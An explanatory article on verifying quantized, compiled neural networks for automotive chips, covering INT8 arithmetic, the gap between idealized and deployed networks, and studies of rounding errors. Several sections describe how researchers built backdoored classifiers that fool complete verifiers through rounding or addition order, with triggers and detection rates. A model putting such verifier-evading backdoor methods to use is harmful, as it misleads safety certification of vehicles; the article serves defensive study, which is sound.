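# Verifying quantized and compiled neural networks on automotive hardware

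## What changes between a trained network and the program that runs on a vehicle chip?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. Cars use such networks to find lane markings, pedestrians and other vehicles in camera images. Testing a network covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In formal verification, a program called the verifier tries to prove that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, which usually contains far more inputs than anyone could run.

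Most verifiers analyze the idealized network, the function with real-valued weights and exact arithmetic. A car runs the deployed network, the function its chip computes. That function depends on the chip's number format and rounding, the order of operations a tool has chosen, and the machine code a compiler has generated. Engineers use one name for both functions because they are close, but they differ, so a proof about the idealized network applies to the deployed network only if someone has shown why it carries over.

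*Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022), written for the chip maker Renesas, describes a lane-keeping assistant that makes a good running example. A neural network labels each camera pixel as part of a lane marking or not. The assistant uses these labels to work out where the car is heading, and it steers if the car is about to drift out of its lane.

A mistake there can hurt people, so the work falls under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A manufacturer that follows it lists the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rates each one for how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event matters, and how well the driver or others could still avert harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (the lowest) to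 D (the highest), or no level where ordinary quality management suffices. Each level is assigned to a safety goal and also applies to the hardware and software that serve that goal. Higher levels require stricter design, testing and evidence. For lane keeping, Guo assumes an ASIL B goal of preventing steering corrections too weak to keep the car in its lane. Chip makers use the same scale, and Texas Instruments' *TDA54 Q1* page lists support for ASIL D throughout or for a mix of ASIL D and ASIL B. This rating applies to the chip and does not establish that a network running on it is correct. The standard also sets conditions for development tools, including compilers.

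### From training to the chip

Engineers train the lane network on graphics processors, usually in PyTorch or TensorFlow and usually in float32, a format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significant digits. Almost every sum and product is rounded to a number the format can hold, so even at this stage the network only approximates the idealized one. These tiny errors can break properties that seem obvious. SoftSign, one of the non-linear functions that designers put between layers, computes x / (|x| + 1), and in real arithmetic a larger x never gives a smaller result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives a float32 counterexample in which 15 yields 0.9375 but 15.00000286 yields about 0.93749994.

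The next step is export, in most toolchains to ONNX, an exchange format that stores a network as a graph of standard operators. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion as largely manual and unverified. The ONNX documentation they consulted defined convolution, the sliding weighted sum that accounts for most of the computation in vision networks, in one sentence with no mathematical definition. ONNX also does not fix the order in which the terms of a sum are added, which can affect the result in floating point. A working group in the ONNX community has begun to draft a stricter profile for safety-related systems.

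Then comes quantization, which replaces the float32 values by small integers or very short floating-point numbers, because the chip computes faster with them. For the DRIVE Thor chip NVIDIA quotes up to 1,000 trillion operations a second in 8-bit integers and up to 2,000 trillion in 4-bit floating point. What an engineer may choose depends on the chip and its toolchain:

- NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor. The release notes for TensorRT 11.0.1, the inference compiler for this platform, list seven formats. NVIDIA (2026) gives FP32, a shortened variant called TF32, the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16, the 8-bit FP8, the 4-bit NVFP4, and INT8. The safety runtime takes FP8 and NVFP4 only inside the network, never at its inputs or outputs, so a network that uses them always mixes formats.
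- Texas Instruments TDA4. Texas Instruments' *TI TVM User’s Guide* (2026) offers a precision of 8, 16 or 32 bits, with 8 as the default.
- Horizon Journey 6. According to Horizon's *Toolchain Overview*, the tools turn float32 models into lower-bit ones such as int8 and int16. An operator list for the J6P from D-Robotics adds float16 for some operators, and for int8 versions of functions such as the arccosine it specifies a lookup table.

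The shortest of these formats are very coarse. Before scaling, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point type can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. The choice of formats is narrower on smaller devices. Köse, Ahmed and Jungeblut found in *Bridging the Gap Between AI Quantization and Edge Deployment* that microcontroller toolchains supported only INT8 in practice, while the 4-bit schemes were only simulated.

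Quantization also requires the range of values in each layer. Texas Instruments' tool estimates these ranges from calibration data, typically two to ten representative input frames (two by default), and derives the scaling factors from them. Two teams that calibrate the same lane-network weights on different road scenes therefore deploy different functions. Guo mentions an alternative, quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it.

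The inference compiler now rewrites the graph. One common rewrite, layer fusion, merges batch normalization into the weights of the preceding convolution, which is possible because batch normalization only rescales the convolution's output by constants once training is over. The result is the same in real arithmetic, but in finite precision the merged weights round differently from the separate ones. Texas Instruments' compiler, a version of the open-source TVM, saves seven snapshots of the graph on the way from the imported model to the final code. It uses a library of hand-optimized layers where it can and generates code for the remaining layers. An option sets whether those remaining layers run on the neural accelerator or on the Arm processor beside it.

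A compiler can carry out a convolution as plain loops, as a matrix multiplication, or by the Winograd or Fourier method. These methods give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently. TensorRT's builder makes such choices while it assembles the engine, NVIDIA's term for the compiled network. NVIDIA has removed an earlier check on whether a network qualified for the safety runtime, because fixed rules applied before the build could not account for fusion decisions or the full range of certified kernels, the small routines that run on the accelerator. The safety runtime in version 11.0.1 does not accept engines built with earlier versions, so customers have to rebuild after an upgrade, and the car may then compute a slightly different function with the same weights.

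Finally, the accelerator executes the code on many units in parallel. How much the whole process changes the network's answer depends on how close the competing scores were. NVIDIA lists a known issue with some object-detection models, in which part of the output falls below a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the reference. This happens because the models select the highest-scoring candidates, and when two scores nearly tie, a small numerical difference changes which detection is selected. NVIDIA says the most confident detections remain accurate.

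Both makers suggest comparing results. Texas Instruments advises running the ONNX model on a desktop first and keeping the output to compare with the board's. NVIDIA plans a reference checker that will run each compiled kernel on the target board with a set of boundary cases. It will report any result that differs from an independent computation by more than a set tolerance. This is a more thorough test than comparing final outputs, but it covers only the chosen inputs and allows differences within the tolerance.

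### One neuron in 8-bit integers

INT8 is common to all three toolchains, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for makers of hardware that runs Google's on-device networks, represents a real number by an integer q, a scale s and a zero point z:

real value = (q − z) × s

The scale is the real value of one integer step. The zero point is the integer that represents the real value 0, and it lets a range such as 0 to 1 use all 256 codes. Qualcomm computes the scale by dividing the width of the real range by the width of the integer range, which gives 1/255 for a range of 0 to 1. To convert a real value to an integer, the quantizer divides it by the scale, rounds, adds the zero point, and clips the result to the range from −128 to 127.

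Google fixes the zero point of the weights at 0 and restricts them to the range from −127 to 127. The reason is cost. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, and with a zero point on the inputs only, the sum separates into

Σ (q_x − z_x) q_w = Σ q_x q_w − z_x Σ q_w

where the last term depends only on constants, so the compiler can work it out in advance. A zero point on the weights would add a term that changes with every image. The neuron's bias, a constant added to the sum, is a 32-bit integer whose scale is the input scale times the weight scale, so that it fits into the same sum without conversion. With zero points at 0 no product exceeds 16,256 in size, and a 32-bit total has room for more than 130,000 of them. Short of overflow this step is exact, and the order of the additions makes no difference.

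The total is too wide for the next layer, which expects 8 bits. Requantization brings it back:

q_y = clip(round(M × total) + z_y), with M = s_x × s_w / s_y

where s_y and z_y belong to the output. M is usually a small fraction. To stay in integer arithmetic, compilers write it as a whole number divided by a power of two, so that the chip multiplies and then shifts the bits to the right. Sophgo's *Quantization*, a chapter in a chip maker's compiler manual, notes that chips generally use a 32-bit or an 8-bit multiplier, and that fewer bits approximate M less closely but run faster.

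A neuron with weights 0.52 and −0.31, no bias, and inputs 0.70 and 0.40 outputs 0.364 − 0.124 = 0.240 in real arithmetic. Suppose the quantized version uses a weight scale of 0.52/127, an input scale of 1/127, an output scale of 0.5/127, and zero points of 0.

- The weights become 127 and −76 (from −75.71).
- The inputs become 89 (from 88.9) and 51 (from 50.8).
- The sum is 127 × 89 − 76 × 51 = 11,303 − 3,876 = 7,427.
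- M is 1.04/127, or about 0.00819, and 7,427 × M is 60.82, which rounds to 61.
- The output 61 stands for 61 × 0.5/127 = 0.2402.

The sum 7,427 stands for 0.2394, which is 0.0006 too low, but the last rounding happened to go up and cancelled most of that error. Some chips shift the bits without rounding, so they would drop the fraction and return 60, which stands for 0.2362.

An output of 61 also covers every sum that represents a value between about 0.2382 and 0.2421. In real arithmetic, a class that scores 0.242 beats one that scores 0.240. After requantization, both scores can be 61, and the winner then depends on how the code breaks ties.

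Clipping can cause larger errors than rounding. With inputs 1.0 and 0, the same neuron should output 0.52. Its integer sum is 16,129, which M scales to 132, and clipping reduces that to 127, which represents 0.5. The error is 0.02, over a hundred times the error in the first example. It occurs because the output scale was chosen for values no higher than 0.5, as can happen when calibration uses only a few frames.

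Even a full specification does not determine exactly what the chip returns. Google says that hardware implementations of its scheme may not be bit-exact, meaning that some bits of the result may differ. It supplies tests with a tolerance for each operation but says it can give no hard guarantees.

### What a verifier proves, and about which network

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

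for every x in the input set, f(x) lies in the allowed set.

The oldest benchmark in the field, which Cordeiro and colleagues use as an illustration, is a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It takes five measurements, including distance, angles and speeds, and picks one of five advisories. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For image networks the usual property is robustness, which requires that every input within a given distance of a reference image receives the same class as that image. A verifier proves robustness by showing that the margin, the winning class's score minus a competing class's score, never falls below zero for any competitor or any input within that distance.

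A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false of the network it claims to describe, and a complete verifier proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that an ordinary search for misclassified inputs is complete for the deployed network if it runs the deployed code and returns "true" whenever it finds nothing, because it cannot find a bad input where none exists. A safety argument needs soundness first. Achieving both is NP-complete even for simple networks, and the worst-case running time of the known exact methods grows exponentially with network size. Many practical tools therefore give up completeness and return "unknown" on hard cases.

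Under this definition, soundness is relative to a network, which for nearly every tool is the idealized one. Szász and colleagues write the deployed network as a separate function r, which depends on the input, the weights and an environment. The environment includes the number format, the hardware, the software optimizations and the order of operations. Verifying r instead of the idealized network changes the problem in several ways. The inputs are limited to those the number format can represent. If the order of operations varies between runs, r(x) is a set of possible outputs, and the property has to hold for all of them. The property also changes, because a margin that is slightly negative in real arithmetic can round to zero, as with the two scores of 61.

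Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between a trained network and its deployed program the implementation gap. A verifier proves properties of the function in an ONNX file. ONNX provides no way to translate that file back to the original implementation, and most publications on verification assume that the proof also holds for the implementation. The gap is wider on a vehicle chip because a quantizer and a compiler also transform the ONNX file into the program that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the gap has already made some certificates false for networks that run in floating point. They also cite accuracy differences of 2.9% between platforms that repeated the same training run and 6% across a whole image-recognition pipeline. Neither figure isolates the effect of moving from the idealized network to the deployed one, because the first includes the randomness of training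 and the second includes camera noise and image processing.

They see two ways to close the gap. One is to verify the program that runs, including its integer or floating-point arithmetic and its order of operations. The other is to verify the idealized network and prove separately that the result holds for the program. Integer arithmetic helps with the first because the order of addition does not affect an integer sum, but it requires encodings that mainstream real-valued verifiers do not use. In their comparison of existing tools, they do not list αβ-CROWN, which they count among the best performers in the field's annual competition, as addressing the implementation gap.

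## Can rounding make a robustness proof false?

Rounding can make a robustness proof false in two ways. First, a verifier usually calculates in floating point, so it can compute a slightly higher margin than the idealized network has. Second, the deployed network also rounds, so its margin can be negative where the idealized network's is positive. The proof is then false for the network in the car, even if the verifier made no error.

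*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) exploits rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation. Some verifiers compute a certified radius, the distance within which no input should change class. Rounding made some of these radii too large, and the attack found misclassified inputs between the true radius and the computed one. Most other work has looked for cases where the network, when run, violates a property the verifier proved.

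### Inputs that refute a complete verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) made the first systematic search for such cases. They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. MIPVerify translates the network into linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron whose input could be either positive or negative. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then searches the allowed inputs for the lowest margin, using 64-bit floating point (float64).

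Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They ran both networks in float32 with five of PyTorch's convolution implementations, two on a CPU and three on a GPU.

Few natural images lie at the edge of what MIPVerify can prove robust, so Jia and Rinard dimmed images to get there. They looked for a brightness factor at which MIPVerify still reported the image as robust but would not if the factor were 10⁻⁷ lower. They then used MIPVerify to find the lowest-margin input near the dimmed image. Finally, they made up to 1,000 rounds of random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, keeping those that lowered the margin the implementation computed. Such small changes can lower the margin because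 rounding makes the output jitter. Changing a single pixel by up to 10⁻⁶ moved the scores by up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in four of the implementations and by up to about 4 × 10⁻⁴ in the fifth, which uses the Winograd method.

The tests covered 320 cases, with 32 images from each set run on five implementations. In 82 cases, 16 from MNIST and 66 from CIFAR-10, the running network misclassified an input although MIPVerify had reported that no such input existed. The Winograd code failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and each of the others failed in 8 to 18. These figures do not measure how often a proof fails on ordinary images, because the dimming was chosen to find the worst brightness for each image. They also do not separate the effect of rounding in the running network from that of rounding in Gurobi.

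Incomplete verifiers are harder to refute because they underestimate robustness. CROWN, a predecessor of αβ-CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust and none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard refuted it with a network they designed. They chose one neuron's bias so that, in real arithmetic, its maximum input is exactly 0 and it never fires. The competing class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN merges layers whose neurons always fire, while the code that runs the network keeps them separate, so the two round differently, as with layer fusion. For all five implementations, Jia and Rinard found inputs on which the neuron fired strongly enough to change the class.

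### A network built to mislead the solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, turned the designed network into a switch. It takes one number between 0 and 1, and a late neuron computes

ω × B − ω + 1

where ω is a huge constant and B equals 1 for inputs up to 0.5 and less above that. In exact arithmetic the result is 1 for the lower half of the inputs. Just above 0.5 it drops below zero, and the neuron outputs 0. The network assigns the lower half to one class and the rest to the other.

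Float64 has 53 significant bits, so if ω is 2⁵⁴ or more, adding 1 to −ω gives −ω and the 1 is lost. The running network keeps the 1 because it adds this bias last, after ω and −ω have cancelled. The solver inside MIPVerify adds the terms in a different order, loses the 1, and computes the same class for all inputs. The solver and the network use the same number format and differ only in the order of addition.

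Zombori and colleagues tried 500 slopes for B with 17 values of ω each, and ran MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK. The class could change in all 8,500 settings, but MIPVerify reported that it could not, whichever solver it used. Because weights as large as ω are conspicuous, the researchers also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers of moderate weights. MIPVerify then gave the wrong answer for every network with ω above 2⁵⁴ and for more than 90% of networks with ω equal to 2⁵⁴.

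They then put the switch into a published MNIST classifier as a backdoor. If the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so an attacker can trigger the backdoor on any of them within the permitted change of 0.1 per pixel. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or could be made so, the same as for the clean network, but the true figure for the backdoored network was 100%.

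In preliminary runs with other verifiers, ReluVal gave the right answer but handled only the simple network. Neurify declared the backdoored classifier safe on all 1,000 images, nnenum on 180 of 980, and RefinePoly on 33 of 980. RefinePoly combines a method designed to be sound for floating point with a solver like MIPVerify's.

### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

These experiments left open whether a cruder proof method has enough slack to absorb the rounding. Lipschitz certification is such a method, and a cheap one. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for a margin if moving the input by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L × d. An input x is then robust within a distance ε if, for every competing class,

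margin at x > L × ε

Certifiers derive L from the weights of the whole network, and it is usually much larger than the sensitivity near any one image.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray that has been formally proven sound for the idealized network. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding when the network runs. The networks were float32 classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Their standard distances are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 respectively, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

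Murray first searched for any counterexample, meaning two inputs within ε of each other that the float32 network classifies differently even though the certifier has certified one of them at ε. The search moved from a test image into another class and then narrowed in on the boundary. He stopped at 30 counterexamples per network and checked each in exact arithmetic. The inputs in each pair were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. With the same networks in float16, the distances were about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, and in float64 they were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

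He then searched for counterexamples the way a user of the certificates would. For each test image certified at the standard distance, he looked for another image within that distance, with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, that the float32 network classified differently. He found none for any of the three networks, though the search can miss cases. Most images pass the check by a margin far larger than the rounding errors, which explains the result.

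Finally, Murray made the rounding errors large by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and a cancelling bias to the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In float32, however, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, and rounding errors in the output layer's long sums grow in proportion to the numbers being added. These errors remain after the biases cancel. He estimates that the change increased the deviation between the deployed and the idealized network about a millionfold.

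Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an ordinary image within that distance that the network classified differently. With biases of three and four million, he refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These counts of refuted certificates are lower bounds on the number of false ones.

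A larger L would not fix this, because the allowance L × ε approaches zero as ε does, while rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For example, rounding to whole numbers turns 0.4999 and 0.5001 into 0 and 1, so the output changes 5,000 times as much as the input. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.5 from opposite sides. L also does not depend on the biases, so the certifier computes the same L for the sabotaged network as for the original. The check needs a separate term for rounding that does not depend on ε.

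### Repairing the verifier's arithmetic

The standard way to handle a verifier's own rounding errors is to replace each number with an interval that is certain to contain the true value. After every operation, the verifier rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With three significant digits, 1.24 × 3.57 = 4.4268 becomes the interval from 4.42 to 4.43. Adding 12.3 gives 16.72 to 16.73, which rounds outward to 16.7 to 16.8. The true sum, 16.7268, lies inside. Over millions of operations, the intervals widen and may become too wide to prove anything.

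Many current tools omit this step. In 2026, Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran four verifiers on nine cases from a competition benchmark with known answers. They switched off the tools' built-in search for counterexamples to test only the proving. αβ-CROWN wrongly declared two networks safe on a CPU, and one of them on a GPU. PyRAT, another verifier, rounds outward on a CPU but cannot do so on a GPU, because PyTorch offers no control over the rounding direction. It wrongly declared the same two networks safe on a GPU. It made no errors on a CPU but finished only one case in the five minutes allowed.

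Nine cases is a small sample, and Tsao and Talbot did not trace each wrong answer to a particular rounding error. In the competition, with the search switched on, αβ-CROWN had answered the whole benchmark correctly. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outward on both kinds of hardware and gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two of the nine cases, both by finding a counterexample.

Calculating with exact fractions avoids rounding but is very slow. The constant L depends on each layer's spectral norm, the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, calculating this norm exactly took tens of hours. Murray runs the same calculation in float64, proves an upper limit on its rounding error and adds that limit to the result. Calculating all the norms for this network then takes 19.5 seconds, and they differ from the exact-fraction results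 by less than one part in ten billion.

### Bounding the network's rounding

None of this accounts for rounding in the deployed network. Murray does so with a deviation bound, a proved upper limit on how far the float32 network can stray from the idealized one at any input within ε. The bound grows layer by layer. For a ReLU network, leaving out a tiny term for results close to zero,

D_k = (‖W_k‖ + κ‖|W_k|‖) × D_(k−1) + κ‖|W_k|‖ × r_(k−1) + u‖b_k‖

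D_k is the bound after layer k, and D_0 is 0 because the network receives its input exactly. W_k is the layer's weight matrix, ‖W_k‖ is its spectral norm, and |W_k| is the same matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The vector b_k holds the biases, and r_(k−1) is an upper limit on the size of the values coming into the layer. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one rounded operation, 2⁻²⁴ in float32. κ accounts for the rounding errors that accumulate in a neuron, and is about (n + 1) × u for a neuron with n inputs.

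The first product in the formula is the deviation from earlier layers, amplified by this layer. The other terms are the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The bound therefore accounts for the sabotage, because adding a million to each of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer raises r to more than 11 million, which increases the error allowance for the output layer.

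The formula holds only if no calculation overflows, that is, exceeds the largest number the format can represent. Before computing each layer's bound, Murray therefore checks that the largest possible single product and the largest possible sum after rounding and bias both stay below that limit. Each check uses the deviation bound from the previous layer, so the checks and bounds are computed together, layer by layer.

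The certificate then compares the deployed network at x with the deployed network at a nearby x′. The Lipschitz constant is valid only for the idealized network, so the argument has to pass from float32 to real arithmetic at x and back again at x′. It pays for the deviation each time:

deployed margin at x − L × ε − E_x − E_ball > 0

E_x is the largest possible error in the margin at x, and E_ball is the largest possible error at any input within ε of x. If the condition holds for every competing class, the deployed network gives every float32 input in that range the same class. The error bound holds for any order in which the code adds the products.

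### What the bound costs

A stricter check certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured this loss on six networks in float32, including one for HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, and two for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other. The last column of the table uses an optional refinement before deployment, which also runs the network in float64 and replaces part of the worst-case bound with the deviation measured there.

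| Network | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, float32 | Certified, float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 and 62-class EMNIST networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have more input values and a larger overall magnitude, averaging 29.2 against 10.6 for EMNIST, so there is more to round, while the certified distance is smaller. Width matters less, though widening the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer still raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. The measurements recovered about four-fifths of that loss.

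Few other verifiers are sound for a network's floating-point execution. FMIPVerify accounts for rounding in a solver-based method, but its evaluation used images of digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Other tools translate the network into C for program verifiers, which so far handle only small networks. Murray found one public tool for networks of his size, ERAN, through its component GPUPoly. GPUPoly bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons and computes these bounds with outward rounding on a graphics card. To cover the network's own rounding, it also widens the result of each multiplication in the analysis.

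That widening compounds as networks get deeper and wider. In its float32 setting, GPUPoly proved that 90.46% of MNIST images were both correctly classified and robust, but it could do so for at most 0.02% of images on each of the other four image networks. Murray also built a more generous version that analyzes in float64 and undercounts the float32 rounding, so it is not sound. It kept 99.6% of GPUPoly's real-arithmetic results on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70% on the others. His certifier with measurements kept at least 98.3% of those results on four networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for GPUPoly on a data-center GPU.

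The comparison is not entirely even. GPUPoly had an easier task because it covered a smaller set of changed images, contained within Murray's. But all the networks were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz certificates, which probably favors his tool. Neither tool lost anything to rounding in float64, and neither certified any images in float16. Float16 is too imprecise for a neuron with 3,072 inputs, for example, because n × u is 1.5 and the bound on the rounding error exceeds the numbers being added.

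Murray checked every numbered theorem in Rocq, a proof assistant that verifies each step of a formal proof. The theorems include results on the overflow conditions and the float64 calculation of the norms. The proofs take some standard facts about spectral norms as axioms. Murray developed the proofs with generative AI and audited the definitions, axioms and main statements himself.

The certificates are issued by a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which has no such proof. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the output of the verified certifier on three networks, and Murray audited the rest by hand. There is also a gap at runtime, because the machine-checked proofs assume standard rounding, but TensorFlow's float32 code replaces extremely small results with zero. Murray extends the theory to that case on paper only, and he ran the networks in his experiments without TensorFlow.

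### An honest developer and an untrusted supplier

If a network is trained in the ordinary way and run in float32, rounding is unlikely to make its robustness certificate false at the usual distances. The certificate itself does not show this, because it would look the same whether the rounding errors were tiny or enormous. A bound on the deviation caused by rounding does, and most of Murray's networks lose few certificates when it is applied. Verifying robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 is not enough, as Jia and Rinard point out, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the difference.

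Many networks on vehicle chips fall outside this reassuring case. Murray's largest float16 counterexample was at a distance of about 0.009, only about sixteen times smaller than the standard distance for CIFAR-10. His certifier covers dense networks, in which every neuron connects to the whole previous layer. He expects the theory to extend to convolutions, but it does not cover fused operators or the special kernels of accelerators. Jia and Rinard suggest using coarse numbers. If every value in a network is a multiple of a fixed step more than twice the largest possible error, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely.

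Rounding is a much greater risk for a carmaker that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust. The supplier can choose weights that make the rounding errors as large as it likes, and this can't be detected from test accuracy or a real-arithmetic certificate. Searching for misclassified inputs can also miss a backdoor. When Zombori and colleagues ran two standard attacks on their backdoored classifier, one succeeded on more than 30% of images and the other on more than 90%. When they spread the trigger pattern over nine pixels instead of one, neither attack found the backdoor.

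Murray's certifier rejected all 598 false certificates he had found on the sabotaged networks. It certified nothing on those networks at the standard distances, so a carmaker that required such certificates would have rejected the networks. Zombori and colleagues propose a less demanding defense against their own attack: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. Ordinary accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two huge weights no longer cancelled exactly. In about half of the altered copies, the backdoor never activates. In a copy where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues suggest that the certifying body could approve the altered network in place of the one the supplier delivered.

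## Does a proof that accounts for rounding survive a different order of operations?

A verifier can account for every rounding error in its own calculation and still prove something false about the chip, because the chip may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can give different results. The float32 format has 24 significant bits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218 but nothing in between. For example, a float32 program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right rounds the first sum back to 2²⁴ and returns 0, while one that cancels the two large numbers first returns 1. In float64, both programs return 1.

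A neuron often adds hundreds or thousands of products. An accelerator divides them among many units and then combines the partial sums. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) explains that if the order depends on which unit finishes first, the effect is the same as randomly shuffling the terms before adding them.

### Two kinds of soundness

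In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds, though computed in floating point, contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce in its environment, including outputs that vary from run to run.

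The paper's central claim is that a verifier can be sound for real arithmetic without being sound for the arithmetic of the deployed network. The reverse can also happen. A float32 chip that adds from left to right computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0, so a verifier that bounds the result by exactly 0 is correct for that chip, even though the real-valued answer is 1.

### Interval analysis with the right and the wrong order

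Interval analysis with outward rounding is theoretically sound. Szász and colleagues prove that it is also practically sound if the verifier follows the chip's order of operations exactly. If one sum is at most as large as another, it stays so after both are rounded to the nearest representable value. The exact sum of the chip's two operands lies between the sums of the interval ends, so the chip's rounded sum stays within the verifier's outward-rounded bounds. Multiplication works the same way, so the argument carries through every operation to the output.

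They also prove that this guarantee can fail when the order of operations differs. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2025) gives an example with three numbers in float64, which can represent only even whole numbers just above 2⁵³.

| Order of addition | Result in float64 | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
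| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

All three intervals contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, so each order is theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds the two ones first and the chip does not, the chip returns 2⁵³, which lies outside the verifier's interval. The opposite mismatch is harmless here because the wide interval contains the results of all three orders.

A difference in number format can cause the same failure. In float64, the interval for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is exactly 1, while a float32 chip that adds from left to right returns 0. The verifier's higher precision makes its bounds tighter, and here they are too tight to include the chip's result.

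### Searching for the worst order

If the order in which the chip adds terms is unknown or changes between runs, the verifier needs bounds that cover every order the chip might use. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines an order as a list of steps, each of which replaces two numbers with their rounded sum. If lists that describe the same calculation are counted once, three terms allow 3 orders, four terms allow 15, and ten terms allow more than 34 million. A neuron connected to every value of a CIFAR-10 image adds 3,072 terms, so trying every order is infeasible.

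A faster method would have to find the order that gives the largest or smallest result without trying the others. Szász and colleagues conjecture that this is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. They draw on Kao and Wang's 2000 proof that finding the order with the smallest worst-case rounding error is NP-hard when the terms include both positive and negative numbers, as a neuron's products usually do. That problem is related but not identical, so the conjecture remains open. The search is harder in a full network because the order in one layer changes the numbers that the next layer adds, and the worst order for a single neuron may not be the worst for the margin.

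However, the conjecture concerns exact bounds. A verifier that accepts looser bounds does not have to find the worst order of operations, just as incomplete verifiers avoid the NP-complete problem of deciding every robustness question.

### Networks that work in one environment and fail in another

Szász and colleagues tested their argument with networks designed to exploit it. Weights and biases are constants, so a designer can make a neuron compute a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ whatever the input is. With left-to-right addition, the neuron outputs 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, and later layers can use this value as a switch for a backdoor. Sums whose results depend on the order of addition can also serve as switches. The computing environment triggers these backdoors, whereas the backdoor of Zombori and colleagues needed a particular pixel value.

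The modified networks scored 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. The second figure is far worse than guessing, so the switch steers the network toward wrong answers. The researchers then tested the networks with ten configurations of well-known verifiers. All ten missed the network that depends on precision and the hardest of the cases that depend on order.

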